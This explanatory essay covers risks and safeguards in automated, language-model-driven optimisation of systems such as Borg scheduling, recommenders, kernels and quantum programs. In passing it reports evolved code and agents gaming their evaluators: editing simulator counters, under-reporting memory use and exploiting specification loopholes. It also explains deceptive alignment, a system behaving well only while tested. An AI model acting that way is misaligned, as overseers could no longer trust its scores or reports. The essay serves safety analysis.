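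The same study attributes the dominance of harmful interactions to poor scheduling. Scheduling here means the order in which a program handles its work, so a search-selected rule for admitting or ordering requests is more likely to cause the problem than Borg's packing rule, which only chooses machines. Better scheduling can also fix the problem. In the study's model of a retry storm, the failure disappears if the server handles original requests before retries, or if clients wait longer after each failed attempt.

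Not every system is at risk. *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in its model, a metastable state requires a feedback cycle, but a cycle alone isn't enough, since an ordinary queue has one and always drains. So engineers can look for dangerous cycles before a release. Isaacs and colleagues built tools that can scan thousands of settings with little computation, then test the suspicious ones in more realistic simulations. But their simulations had covered at most three connected services, and they leave out details such as competition for a processor. *It Is OK to Be Metastable* (Charapko, 2024) adds that some systems can't avoid the vulnerable state.

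### A dependency that accuracy doesn't measure

The AWS server manager lost its leases because it depended on the database. Google had to avoid a more awkward dependency when it added machine learning to Borg.

Google designed three scheduling methods around the model that predicts virtual machines' remaining lifetimes. When a host needs maintenance or reorganising, one of these methods, LARS, first moves the virtual machines with the longest predicted remaining life, so that the others may finish before their turn. Worah and Maas report results for LARS only from simulation, where it reduced moves by about 4.5%. The method in production since early 2024 helps choose hosts for new virtual machines.

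Companies commonly run such models on dedicated servers. At Google, the scheduler Borg would have scheduled those servers while also depending on the model, creating a circular dependency. Worah and Maas warn that a failure in the model's servers could then have spread to Borg. Measuring the model's accuracy would not have revealed this risk, because its predictions would have been equally good wherever it ran.

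Google compiled the model into the Borg program instead. This removed the circular dependency and meant that engineers tested and released the model together with Borg. The compiled model takes 9 microseconds per prediction, which is 780 times faster than a comparable system with separate servers. However, a new version of the model has to wait for a Borg release, though Ling and colleagues found that the model's accuracy stayed high even a month later.

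This model came from ordinary training, but a search-selected artifact that relied on outside services could create the same problem. AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula doesn't rely on them, because it needs only four numbers that Borg already has.

### Behaviour that nobody promised

Other programs can also come to depend on an artifact. The best-documented example comes from human engineering. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (Kutenin, 2022) describes an attempt to replace a standard C++ sorting function with a faster one.

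The function is guaranteed to put items in order, but not to keep tied items in any particular order. If a program sorts people by age, two 40-year-olds may come out in either order. The old code happened to order ties consistently, and programmers had unknowingly relied on this. To find out where, Google's engineers shuffled the items before each sort and ran all of the company's tests dozens of times. A couple of thousand tests depended on details that were never guaranteed by the sorting and selection functions, and fixing them took about a year.

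Most of these tests compared a program's output with a saved copy, so a failure didn't always mean anything important had broken. More seriously, if two services compress the same data and compare checksums, but only one has the new sorting code, the checksums may differ and data may be lost. In a few places, the engineers had to keep the old code so that teams could switch later.

An evaluator that scored sorting functions on correctness and speed would have approved the replacement, which met both criteria. Automated search could make this problem more frequent by producing more replacements. Kutenin also describes small sorting routines from reinforcement learning that were added to the same library, but he doesn't blame them for the broken tests.

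Engineers can prevent some hidden dependencies by deliberately varying whatever they haven't promised. Abseil's *Performance Tip of the Week #93* explains that one of Google's hash functions, which turn data into short codes, starts from a random number. Tests can't rely on its exact output, so Google's engineers have been able to improve it several times since. Meta instead keeps the unpromised details the same, by requiring a new kernel to reproduce the old output bit for bit. Neither method prevents every hidden dependency, because a program may also depend on how long another one takes to run.

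### Many copies failing together

Large companies run the same code on thousands of machines. Suppose 1,000 machines each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about one machine fails per day, and the others can take over its work. If all the machines share a defect that the same event triggers, they all fail together about once every three years. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but in the second, spare machines running the same code don't help.

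Two outages in 2025 were of this kind, though neither company attributed its outage to a search-selected artifact. Google released new code, one region at a time, for checking customers' quotas. According to Google's report, quoted by Willison (2025), the faulty part never ran during the release because only a particular kind of policy change would trigger it. On 12 June, somebody added a policy with blank fields. The policy spread worldwide within seconds and crashed the program everywhere. Google also wrote, in a passage quoted in ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, that a feature flag, a switch for turning on new code gradually, would have exposed the fault before the public release.

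In November, a database change at the internet company Cloudflare doubled the size of a file used to detect bots. Matthew Prince, its chief executive, wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the file went to every machine on the network and exceeded a limit in the software that read it. Cloudflare has since said that, where possible, its products will use the last configuration known to work.

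A gradual release limits this kind of failure only if the event that triggers the defect occurs while some machines still run the old version. The cache rule that could release the same memory twice, for example, might have run without error throughout a month-long release. Running both versions for longer gives more protection but delays part of the new version's gain. Google tried lifetime-based scheduling on half the machines in some pools. A policy that placed virtual machines badly would have affected only that half, but a bug that crashed the shared scheduler could have stopped new placements on both halves.

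## When does optimisation continue after release?

Optimisation can continue after release if a company compares deployed versions regularly, such as every week, and automatically uses the results to select the next one. This search would measure effects that no simulator had included. In contrast, when Google tried lifetime-based scheduling on half the machines in some pools, people compared the two halves and decided which policy to keep. Optimisation can also continue inside an artifact that tries out options and chooses among them while people are using it.

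### How live results can favour influence

Suppose the bakery's van makes 40 stops in town, at 3 minutes each, and 5 at outlying farms, at 12 minutes each. The bakery scores rules by minutes per stop. Rule A visits each farm when the van is nearest to it. Rule B leaves the farms until last, which adds 4 minutes to the round, and after a month of late bread the farms cancel their orders.

| | Stops | Minutes | Minutes per stop |
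|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 45 | 180 | 4.00 |
| Rule B, before the farms cancel | 45 | 184 | 4.09 |
| Rule B, after the farms cancel | 40 | 120 | 3.00 |

A would win every time in a simulator that replays last spring's orders, because the farms in the recording can't cancel. A would also win a week-long live trial. B would win a two-month live trial because it drives away the customers who are hardest to serve, although nothing in its code refers to losing customers.

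Selection favours this kind of influence when candidates differ in their influence, the influence lasts long enough to affect a score, and that score helps decide which candidates survive. It also matters whose score changes. If the bakery used A and B on alternate days, the farms might still cancel, but both rules would produce the same 40-stop round, so B would gain no advantage over A.

Small influences add up over repeated rounds of selection. Once B has won, the next candidates will be variants of B, and one that also deters the slower customers in town may beat it. A rule tested once in a simulator could lose the bakery just as many customers, but only by accident. As in performative prediction, the rule changes the data, but here those changes also help determine which rules are kept.

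### Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's experiments

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) used small simulations to study auto-induced distributional shift, a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. Their main example is a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict.

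The researchers call an incentive "hidden" if a learner would not pick up the rewarded behaviour more often than chance, however long it trained. The incentive to change the audience can stay hidden when each training step rewards only the current prediction. They asked whether adding an outer loop of selection would reveal it without any change to the score.

The outer loop was population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. After each interval, it replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each copy keeps everything the original has learned, much as a code search copies a whole program before editing it.

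The first test was a guessing game. At each step, the learner guessed two random numbers that both averaged zero, so guessing zero for each minimised the expected squared error in that step. But if the second guess was above 0.5, the first number would not vary in the next step. Guessing just over 0.5 added about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current step and made the next step easier.

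In the second test, the learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, and the researchers set the learners to value only that round, so a learner that behaved as intended would defect. Yet a learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round, while one that always defects gets −0.5.

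Ordinary training almost never revealed the hidden incentive in either test. With the outer loop and a large population, the learners often sacrificed current reward for future reward. Shorter intervals between rounds of selection made this more common because they gave the outer loop more chances to select.

Cooperation emerged even when the outer loop selected after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner which cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it is already receiving the benefit. A short measurement window therefore doesn't guarantee safety if candidates keep behaving the same way from one window to the next. Cooperation can also emerge without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard learning method, was also set to ignore future rewards, and it ended up cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

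The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of cooperating goes to the next learner to arrive. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, though with ten learners and selection after every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The researchers then simulated a news site. Showing an article to a type of user always increased that type's interest in its topic, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. The recommender was a very small neural network, scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. Because these rules make the audience change under any recommender, the experiment tested only whether the outer loop would increase the change.

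Across 20 paired trials with 20 learners each, the outer loop produced higher accuracy sooner, but the audience and its interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. At the same accuracy, the outer loop caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below.

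Context swapping did not work well on the news site, so it isn't a general solution. The experiments show that selection can favour influence without anyone asking for it, but they can't show how large the effect would be on a real site, where users' interests have many other causes.

### What self-revising systems score

Some systems that improve automatically never select on live results. *HELIOS* (2026) uses a language model to evolve rules for managing computing across several cloud providers, but only offline, and one fixed program then runs inside a layer of guardrails. In *Try Before You Evolve* (2026), a language model rewrites the training code of recommenders. Each version is scored on how highly it ranks items that people in old records went on to choose, and those people can't respond to the new version.

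*AUTOPOIESIS* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for clusters that run language models, which revises its own policy while serving requests. One of the policy's two functions decides when to reorganise the cluster, and the other decides which chips should run which models. While the current policy runs, a separate process rewrites both functions in search of a better version, which can replace the old one without interrupting service. In one set of tests, a search took less than ten minutes.

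The search scores candidates on a recent snapshot of request arrivals and available machines. A simulator replays the snapshot and estimates how long each candidate would take to finish all the work. The total includes time spent running on an outdated plan and time lost switching plans. In one example, a candidate that reorganised the cluster five times instead of twice cut the total from 44.8 to 33.5 seconds. Only the time a candidate takes to compute its plans is measured directly.

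Although the system is called "self-evolving", the score doesn't include the live policy's own performance. Jiang and colleagues report an average improvement of 34% over systems with fixed policies, but they used recorded traffic with artificial fluctuations, so no users could respond to the changes.

With real users, a policy could still affect later searches by changing the traffic. If slow service led people to send fewer long requests, the next snapshot would contain fewer of them. Every candidate would replay that same snapshot, so the policy that caused the change would benefit only if the new traffic happened to suit it better than the other candidates. It would then stay in place, and its close variants would also have an advantage because each search starts from the previous one's best candidates. This could preserve both the policy and the traffic it had produced, but it is a much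 weaker pressure than selecting directly on live results.

Live results have a larger role at Shopee, an online marketplace. *Let the Agent Steer* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Sortify, which adjusts seven numbers in the formula that ranks products. About every four hours, Sortify tries 5,000 combinations on logged data and publishes the one with the highest score. The score is mainly sales value's share of influence on the ranking, with penalties for settings that break limits protecting orders and advertising.

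Sortify then uses live results to correct the scorer. It compares sales, orders and advertising revenue with those of a control group, and updates its estimates of how offline scores translate into live results. It also changes the penalties when settings break a limit. A language model can adjust both the estimates and the penalties within fixed bounds. Live sales therefore affect which of the 5,000 combinations will win next time, but only through the scorer.

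In one country, the measured effect on sales went from −3.6% to +9.2% within seven rounds. Each round had only three and a half hours of data, so the best of the seven figures probably overstates the effect. A test in a second country is more convincing because the team froze the settings after 23 rounds and ran them for seven days. Sales per user rose by 4.15% and advertising revenue by 3.58%, and Shopee adopted the settings in full.

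A change in shopping habits that takes a week to develop comes too late to help a setting that lasts four hours, but it can help later settings that inherit the same customers. If successive settings resemble each other, the short rounds may offer less protection than they seem to, for the reason Krueger and colleagues gave for their single-step result.

YouTube's system comes closest to the bakery's long trial. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two language-model agents that propose and test changes to the model that ranks videos. The offline agent writes changes and scores them on past data, using either the model's prediction error or a substitute such as how well its predictions match long viewing sessions. Once a day, the online agent ranks the candidates, tests the best ones on a share of live traffic and ends unpromising experiments. The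 live results go into a journal that both agents use for later proposals.

The most important measures are "north star" business metrics, which YouTube intends to reflect long-term user satisfaction. Wang and colleagues report them only as a "YouTube-level" and a "surface-level" metric. The agents can also rewrite the reward used to train the ranking model. One new reward, which included a signal of whether a user was actively engaging with the site, raised the YouTube-level metric by 0.05% and the surface-level metric by 0.17%.

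The clearest case of selection on production results is a later adjustment to four numbers in the reward. The agents tested values only in live experiments, with no offline score. In two weeks they found values that raised the two metrics by 0.05% and 0.21%, after people had tried for months without improving both. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain is 0.01% to 0.08%. The system can run around 100 experiments a week, and if none had a real effect, two or three would still show a significant gain by chance.

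All three conditions for favouring influence probably hold here. Different rewards lead to different recommendations, viewers can form habits during an experiment, and live metrics partly determine which candidates continue. This is outcome steering, which YouTube intends, since the search chooses rewards for their effects on viewers. The danger is that a metric may rise because people have formed a habit they would rather not have, and the published percentages can't distinguish this from people enjoying the videos more. Wang and colleagues report no evidence of such unwanted habits.

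The agents' instructions include constraints, such as a limit on how far a particular metric may rise. People supply the initial research idea and review the results at the end, but the online agent chooses which candidates to test on viewers.

Live experiments also remove one advantage of selection, that a rejected candidate affects nothing. *Selection vs Control* discusses the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value and receives a reward from each choice. Demski counts it as control, even though the options' values don't change, because every choice has real results. The same is true at YouTube, where a rejected candidate has already chosen videos for real people.

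Engineers usually want to know which version produced which result. *OpenLoopEvolve* (2026) includes a closed loop and updates a language-model agent's policy from recent runs. It switches versions only between tasks, so each result belongs to one version. It also monitors new versions and can return to the old one if performance falls. Linking each result to one version makes this possible, but it also credits each version for its own influence, which context swapping is designed to prevent.

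### A faster kernel for the next model

AlphaEvolve has also helped to build the models that later searches can use. Gemini writes AlphaEvolve's edits, and Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to speed up a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. The kernel became 23% faster and Gemini's training time fell by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up about a twentieth of the training time.

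This is causal feedback, since the search improved a component that helps to train its own language model. But the search did not select kernels for that effect, because the evaluator timed each kernel without training a new Gemini with it and measuring how well that model could search. The search would still have selected the fastest kernel even if it had led to a model that was worse at writing code.

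Cutting training time by 1% doesn't make a model better by itself, though Google could use the saved time for more training. If ten successive generations each cut training time by 1%, the total reduction would be 9.6%, and each generation would need a new source of savings.

To select for better searching, somebody would have to score candidates by how well later searches perform. Training a full-sized model for each candidate would take far too much compute. AlphaEvolve has an optional mode that needs less, in which the language model generates instructions for its own prompts and the system evolves them in a separate database alongside the solutions. An instruction is useful only if it leads to better programs, so this presumably favours better searching, but only during that run.

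### What an artifact can choose for itself

Even in an open loop, a search may return something that goes on making choices after the search has ended. Artifacts differ greatly in how much they can choose:

| Artifact | What it can choose after release | If its outputs begin to have different effects |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula, such as Borg's packing score | Nothing, since the same inputs always give the same score | It carries on as before |
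| Adaptive controller, such as heating that adjusts its own timing | Values for a few settings, within set ranges | It adjusts those settings |
| Search program, such as a route planner | Any option it can generate and score | It carries on until someone updates its data or model |
| Agent, such as a coding assistant with access to a computer | A series of actions, including what to find out next | It may notice and try another method |

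The table ranks artifacts by the range of their choices, which is only a rough guide to danger. A fixed formula used on every machine in a company can do more harm than an agent confined to one test computer.

A search program can consider far more options than an adaptive controller, but it may be less responsive to the world because it chooses using a model. *Selection vs Control* explains how the two can combine. A chess program is a controller because it plays one real game in which every move counts, but it picks each move by searching through many possible ones. The search can be only as good as the program's model, while the program's success as a controller depends on what happens in the real game.

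A user can ask AlphaEvolve to evolve a search program that must find a solution within a fixed computing budget, instead of evolving the solution directly. Novikov and colleagues obtained their best-known mathematical result this way, when a search algorithm developed by AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Anyone who uses the result follows a fixed list of multiplications and doesn't need to run the search program.

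Some of the policies that Autopoiesis evolves keep searching after deployment. Each time the cluster needs a new plan, they use a solver to compare many ways of assigning models to chips. Jiang and colleagues included a solver-based policy among the starting candidates, so the system didn't invent internal search from nothing. But the language model did change the solver's objective, which was originally to minimise the time at which the slowest model finishes. It added a small second term, 0.05 times a weighted sum of all the finishing times, with heavier weights for larger models.

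Suppose three models, from smallest to largest, would all finish in 100 seconds under one plan, and in 40, 40 and 102 seconds under another (these times are invented). The original aim favours the first plan. With weights of 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the new objective gives the first plan 130 and the second 121.75, so the solver picks the second. The change could improve the score in the outer search because it helped the solver find good plans quickly.

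Agents have the widest choice of actions. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues describe a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The search tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of working versions to build on. The agent's success rate on the SWE-bench benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. Selection uses only test tasks, so the loop is open. But the selected agent can read files, run commands and change its approach when something fails.

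Recommenders are moving in the same direction. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys recommenders that use language-model agents. Besides suggesting items, such an agent may question the user, call other programs, add goods to a cart or make a reservation. If it also updates its memory from users' responses, it can adapt to the world without an outer search.

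### When does an artifact have a goal of its own?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because its designer optimised it to, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

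When one optimiser produces another, the paper calls the first the base optimiser and the second a mesa-optimiser. The base objective is the score used to select the artifact, and the mesa-objective is the score the artifact uses to select its own outputs. The two can differ because selection requires only that the artifact did well during the search.

Autopoiesis's plan solver fits this definition almost exactly. The base objective is the total time to finish the recorded work, and the solver's own objective is the weighted formula. Both are visible in the code. The solver's goal is very modest, and it searches only among plans for the cluster.

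Hubinger and colleagues also give a simple model of when selection would favour internal search. Let P be the total optimisation effort that the base optimiser can spend, and let N be the number of different situations, each needing its own policy. Making an artifact that can do x units of optimisation for itself costs f(x). The effort that benefits each situation is then

(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x. With 5 situations, a ready-made set of rules (x = 0) gets 200 units of effort per situation, while an artifact with x = 100 gets 100. With 20 situations, the rules get 50 units per situation and the searching artifact still gets 100. Internal search works better when there are too many situations to prepare for individually. The model assumes that the situations have nothing in common, which is rarely true. For example, Borg handles a huge variety of jobs, but one simple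 principle about matching proportions works well for most of them.

Hubinger and colleagues also expect a preference for short programs to favour mesa-optimisers, since a general search method can be shorter than a long list of rules. They expect a preference for fast programs to do the opposite. They offer a speculative conjecture that the smallest circuit for a problem can never be a mesa-optimiser. If that is right, a search that only shrinks circuits is unlikely to end with a mesa-optimiser.

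A high score is poor evidence that an artifact has a goal. The cache rule that under-reported its memory use got an inflated score without representing the score or trying to raise it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a bottle cap can be described as having the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but this description doesn't explain the cap's behaviour.

Better evidence would come from inside the artifact. An investigator could look for an objective, a set of options, and a procedure that uses the objective to choose among them. Changing the objective should then change the choices predictably. This check is easy for the plan solver and quickly rules out Borg's packing formula. It is much harder for a neural network, whose objective, if it has one, would be spread across many numerical weights.

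An investigator can also create conditions in which two possible goals lead to different behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things. If it wanders aimlessly in a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, it has failed to generalise, but if it skilfully navigates to the red objects, it has probably learned the wrong goal. The evidence would be stronger if it found a new route after someone blocked the first. The test can still mislead, because a capable system might behave as its designers wish until it is no longer being tested, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment.

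Even convincing evidence that an agent built on a language model has a goal wouldn't show that the search produced the goal. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the code around its language model but leaves the model unchanged, so a goal could have come from the model's earlier training. To check, researchers could run the first and last versions of the agent with the same language model. If only the last version pursued the goal, selection would be the likely cause. Running the last version with a different language model would then show whether the goal depended on the original model.

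## What limits the effects of a released artifact?

Other code limits what Borg's packing rule can do by removing machines that can't run a job before the rule chooses one. Engineers can also look for errors in the evaluator, prove properties of the selected artifact, select less strictly, or release the artifact to only a few machines at first. Each of these steps reduces performance or takes time or money, and none covers every effect.

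### Narrow interfaces

Dwivedula and colleagues designed Vulcan to prevent the faults in their pilot studies, where evolved cache rules had misreported their memory use and edited the simulator's counters. In Vulcan, the language model writes only the part of a rule that makes the decision. Developers write the trusted code around it, which determines when the rule runs, collects the raw data and carries out the decision.

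The decision takes one of two forms. A RANK function scores each candidate so that the developers' code can sort them, which is useful for choosing what to drop from a cache. A VALUE function calculates one number, such as a processor's clock speed, from the state of the system. Both are stateless, so they keep no data between calls. If a rule needs history, the model can attach a "listener", a library module that keeps a running average or similar statistic. Developers check each listener once and can then reuse it in other systems.

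In the cache example, trusted code records each item's arrival time and last use. To make room, it samples 32 items, calls the evolved function on each and removes the one with the lowest score. The function only returns a number, so it cannot change a counter or understate its memory use.

It could still crash or run forever if the model wrote it in an ordinary programming language. Vulcan therefore requires Anvil, a small language whose guarantees come from what it leaves out:

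| Anvil has no | So a program can't |
|---|---|
| Pointers or arrays | Touch memory that isn't its own, or release the same memory twice |
| Memory allocation or lasting storage | Use more and more memory over time |
| Recursion or loops without a limit | Run forever |

The compiler rejects any program that breaks these rules and translates the rest into C, so nobody has to review each program for such bugs. The guarantee holds only if the listeners are safe too, and a memory error in one of them would affect every rule that used it. A program that is certain to finish can still be slow.

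Restrictions can reduce performance. In the pilot design where evolved code only chose among eight items, the best rule barely beat a standard one. Vulcan seems to lose much less. Dwivedula and colleagues tested it on finishing cloud jobs before a deadline, where a VALUE function chooses between a cheap spare machine, a full-price machine and waiting. When each search ran for 100 rounds, Vulcan's rule saved 1.7 times as much as the best rule from an unrestricted search, perhaps because Vulcan had less code to get right. The full system saved about 2.6 times as much as a version without listeners.

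Vulcan's rule also saved 4.9 times as much, relative to a simple greedy rule, as the best human-designed one. This ratio makes Vulcan's advantage sound larger than it is, because the human-designed rule cost more than the greedy one in 52% of cases and so had a small average saving.

A policy can execute safely and still have bad effects. A function that always chose to wait would satisfy all of Anvil's guarantees and never finish a job. The evaluator would detect that, but it might not detect a problem that appears only at scale. If thousands of customers used a rule that switched to full-price machines whenever spare ones looked scarce, they might all switch at once. A simulator that replays recorded availability for one job at a time can't reproduce the resulting shortage.

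Code can also cause a forbidden effect through permitted actions. In *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy*, Kon, Jain and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents design a prefetcher, a circuit that guesses which data a processor will need and fetches it into a cache in advance. The researchers followed the rules of a design competition, which bar a prefetcher from directly changing which data the cache discards. The agents found that requesting data already in the cache makes it look recently used, so the cache keeps it longer. The design passed every automated check, and here the effect was useful. A limit on the effect itself, like the forced merge in the database example, is harder to get around, but setting one requires knowing what to limit and where.

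### Searching for cases where a rule fails

An evaluator with a fixed set of test cases rewards rules that suit those cases. *RAISE* (Liu, Figalli and colleagues, 2026) adds a second search to change the test set. Every five generations, this search varies 18 numbers that determine the mix of inputs, looking for the mix on which the current best rule performs worst. Each new case must stay within a set distance of a training case. The system then adds it to the test set and rescores all the surviving rules. The second search uses no language model, so it adds only computing time.

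One of their tasks was packing items into bins as the items arrive. The methods in the table below trained on five cases, except EoH-S, which trained on 128 varied ones. EoH is an earlier search method that uses language models. Best fit is the old rule of putting each item in the fullest bin with room for it. Waste is the number of extra bins used, as a percentage of the theoretical minimum, averaged over five kinds of input that differ from the training cases.

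| Method | Average waste |
|---|---|
| Best fit | 1.95% |
| EoH | 4.78% |
| EoH-S | 1.83% |
| RAISE, distance 0.001 | 2.86% |
| RAISE, distance 0.002 | 1.67% |
| RAISE, distance 0.005 | 2.02% |
| RAISE, distance 0.010 | 1.93% |

EoH's evolved rule wasted more than twice as much as best fit, and about 18 times as much on one kind of input. A company that released it after checking only the training cases would have been better off using best fit. RAISE beat best fit in nine of twelve combinations of bin size and number of items. It lost only with 1,000 items, the smallest number tested.

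The improvement depends on choosing the right distance. At 0.001, RAISE did worse than best fit. Liu and colleagues used 0.002 in their main comparison. That was the best of the four settings on these same test inputs, so the published advantage is probably a little too large. RAISE also doesn't guarantee good worst-case performance. It ranks rules by their average over the collected cases, because ranking them by the single worst case let one odd input dominate the selection.

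*Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues, 2025) presents Robusta, a system that also explains the failures to the language model. The researchers started with a rule Microsoft uses to route network traffic, which sends small flows along their shortest paths and then finds the best routes for the rest. An analysis program finds inputs where the rule falls furthest short of the best possible routing and compares the rule's decisions with the best ones. The language model turns the differences into suggestions and uses them to write new rules.

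In one group of bad cases, many small flows had taken the capacity that a few large ones needed. Robusta's rule for that group routes the large flows first. The rule is slower and might do worse in other cases, so an operator would use it only when traffic fits the pattern. Across their tests, Karimi and colleagues report worst-case performance about 28 times better than FunSearch's, an earlier system that also evolves programs with a language model. On a larger network not used in the search, the worst shortfall fell from 46% to 27%.

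However, the analysis program needs a mathematical model of the rule it examines, and language models couldn't reliably write one for each new rule. Karimi and colleagues therefore found hard cases only for Microsoft's original rule and reused them throughout the search. A new rule may have weaknesses that those cases don't expose. RAISE avoids this by searching for hard cases again as the leading rule changes.

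Both systems vary the evaluator's inputs and leave the rest of its model unchanged. For the bakery, such a search could find that a December-like set of orders ruins the round, but not that the van blocks a lane, because no set of orders adds other cars to the simulation. Harder inputs also don't help if the scoring is wrong. *AgentDiscover* (2026) excludes the original scores on a signal-processing task because candidates could cheat the evaluator. It reports new scores from a corrected evaluator, but somebody had to notice the flaw before it could be corrected.

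### Cheap tests and faithful tests

A test that closely resembles real use may take hours per candidate, so engineers often give every candidate a quick, rough test first and run slower, more faithful tests only on the promising ones. This limits the harm from errors in the quick test, provided the slower tests don't share them.

In DuoDiscover, a framework published in October 2026, agents also build the quick tests themselves. Kon and colleagues extended it to hardware and used the result, DuoArchitect, to find their prefetcher. The final search lasted about 13 days:

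| Test | Time per design | Designs tested |
|---|---|---|
| Quick tests that agents could rewrite | 1 second to 34 minutes | About 19,800 |
| Fixed set of recorded workloads | 2 to 3.6 hours | 1,521 |
| Official set, mostly of workloads new to the search | 25 to 28.5 hours | 22 |

The agents began with a quick test that used 56 recordings of programs. It put 86% of pairs of designs in the same order as the fixed set did, though this figure is based on only 22 pairs. Agents often cut the number of recordings to save time. Agreement fell to 77% with 16 to 20 recordings and to 50%, no better than chance, with six or fewer. About four fifths of the pairs that Kon and colleagues checked came from tests with 15 recordings or fewer.

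An evaluator that the search can rewrite is not a safeguard by itself, because an agent could raise a design's score by weakening the test, intentionally or not. DuoArchitect is protected from this because agents use the quick tests they can edit only to decide which designs to submit. The system then runs a frozen copy of each submitted design in a clean copy of the simulator that agents can't edit, and selects designs by their results on the fixed set. When working quick tests predicted an improvement, the fixed set also showed one in 60 of 69 cases.

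A noisy quick test can reject a good design, which then never reaches the fixed set, so Kon and colleagues' conclusion that such a test can't hurt the run is too strong. Rejecting good designs makes the search less effective, but it doesn't make the released design less safe.

The final design also kept most of its advantage on new workloads. With four programs running at once on a processor with halved caches, it was 14.0% faster than the standard prefetcher on the 14 combinations used in the search and 12.0% faster on 469 others.

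Still, all three tests use the same simulator. The slower ones cover more workloads for longer, but they don't check whether the simulator behaves like a real chip. If a real cache ignored requests for data it already held, the trick for keeping data longer would stop working, and none of the tests would have revealed this.

### What a formal proof covers

People can't always compensate for weak tests by reading the code. In *CompoundingKernel* (2026), the median kernel is around 7,000 lines long, and agents write such kernels faster than people can audit them. *CompoundingKernel* also warns that any search that can find fast kernels will find holes in the program that checks them.

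A formal proof can cover every input at once. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) had teams of Gemini agents design programs for quantum computers and prove them correct. Most of these programs are too large to test, because no existing quantum computer could run them and ordinary computers can't simulate them.

The researchers write a specification in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The specification states which starting conditions the program must handle, what result it must produce, and how to calculate its resource use. The agents supply the program, a claimed figure for its resource use, and proofs that the program is correct and the figure is right. A separate verifier then checks the proofs and confirms that no agent has changed the theorems, definitions or permitted assumptions.

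One program simulates a fast particle losing energy in hydrogen fuel, which matters for fusion research. The proof guarantees that the simulated motion stays within a set error for every physically allowed state of the 218 electrons. Multiplying the program's number of qubits (the quantum equivalent of bits) by its number of T gates (a resource-intensive operation) gives a product 11.8 times smaller than that of the best earlier design.

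Much of this saving depends on the program receiving a physically allowed state. Two electrons with the same spin can't occupy the same place, and the agents used this fact to cut the number of repeated steps by a factor of 12.8, though each step uses 1.42 times as many T gates. If a fault elsewhere gave the program a state that breaks this rule, the proof would not apply.

The proof also inherits any mistake in the specification. Some agents exploited how the specification counted one type of gate and improved their official score without improving the circuit. The proofs were valid, so the verifier couldn't reject them, and people and agents had to find these loopholes and revise the specification.

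Even an accurate count may measure the wrong thing. Another program calculates the arcsine function with 100 qubits and 3,698 T gates, which multiply to a cost of 369,800. A program with 200 qubits and 1,849 T gates would have the same cost, but a machine with 150 qubits could run only the first. Shirobokov and colleagues expect qubits to be scarcer than gates on early machines, so weighting the two equally may favour the wrong designs. Their specifications also leave out error correction, the routing of information between qubits, and the physical layout of the hardware.

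Proof takes expert work, and a demanding specification can make the result less efficient. For example, the specification for a chemistry simulation requires correct behaviour even in states that can't occur in nature, in order to match earlier work. This rules out shortcuts like the one in the fusion program.

Allowing only edits that provably preserve what circuits do is an easier way to keep them correct, but Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* that this confines the search to variations on an existing design. They let language models propose entire circuits and had an independent evaluator check each one. The search found a new structure for one arithmetic task and reduced the main resource requirements in the other seven. Where a problem allows a small rate of error, a design can leave out parts needed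 only for rare inputs, which is safe if those inputs stay rare.

A proof could establish that Borg's packing rule never divides by zero for any job Borg accepts. Proving that the rule never overloads a network link would require a formal model of the network and its traffic. Any error in that model would carry over to the guarantee.

### Selecting less strictly

A safeguard can protect against hidden flaws without identifying them. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes choosing at random among the good options instead of always taking the best. The method starts with a base distribution, a way of producing candidates whose average harm is acceptable. A quantilizer with parameter q picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution, ranked by score, so if q is 0.01, it picks from the top 1%.

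This gives a bound on any harm, including harm that the scorer omits:

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × average harm in the base distribution

The bound holds because choosing only from the top fraction q makes each candidate at most 1/q times as likely as before. In the worst case, all the harmful candidates are in that fraction.

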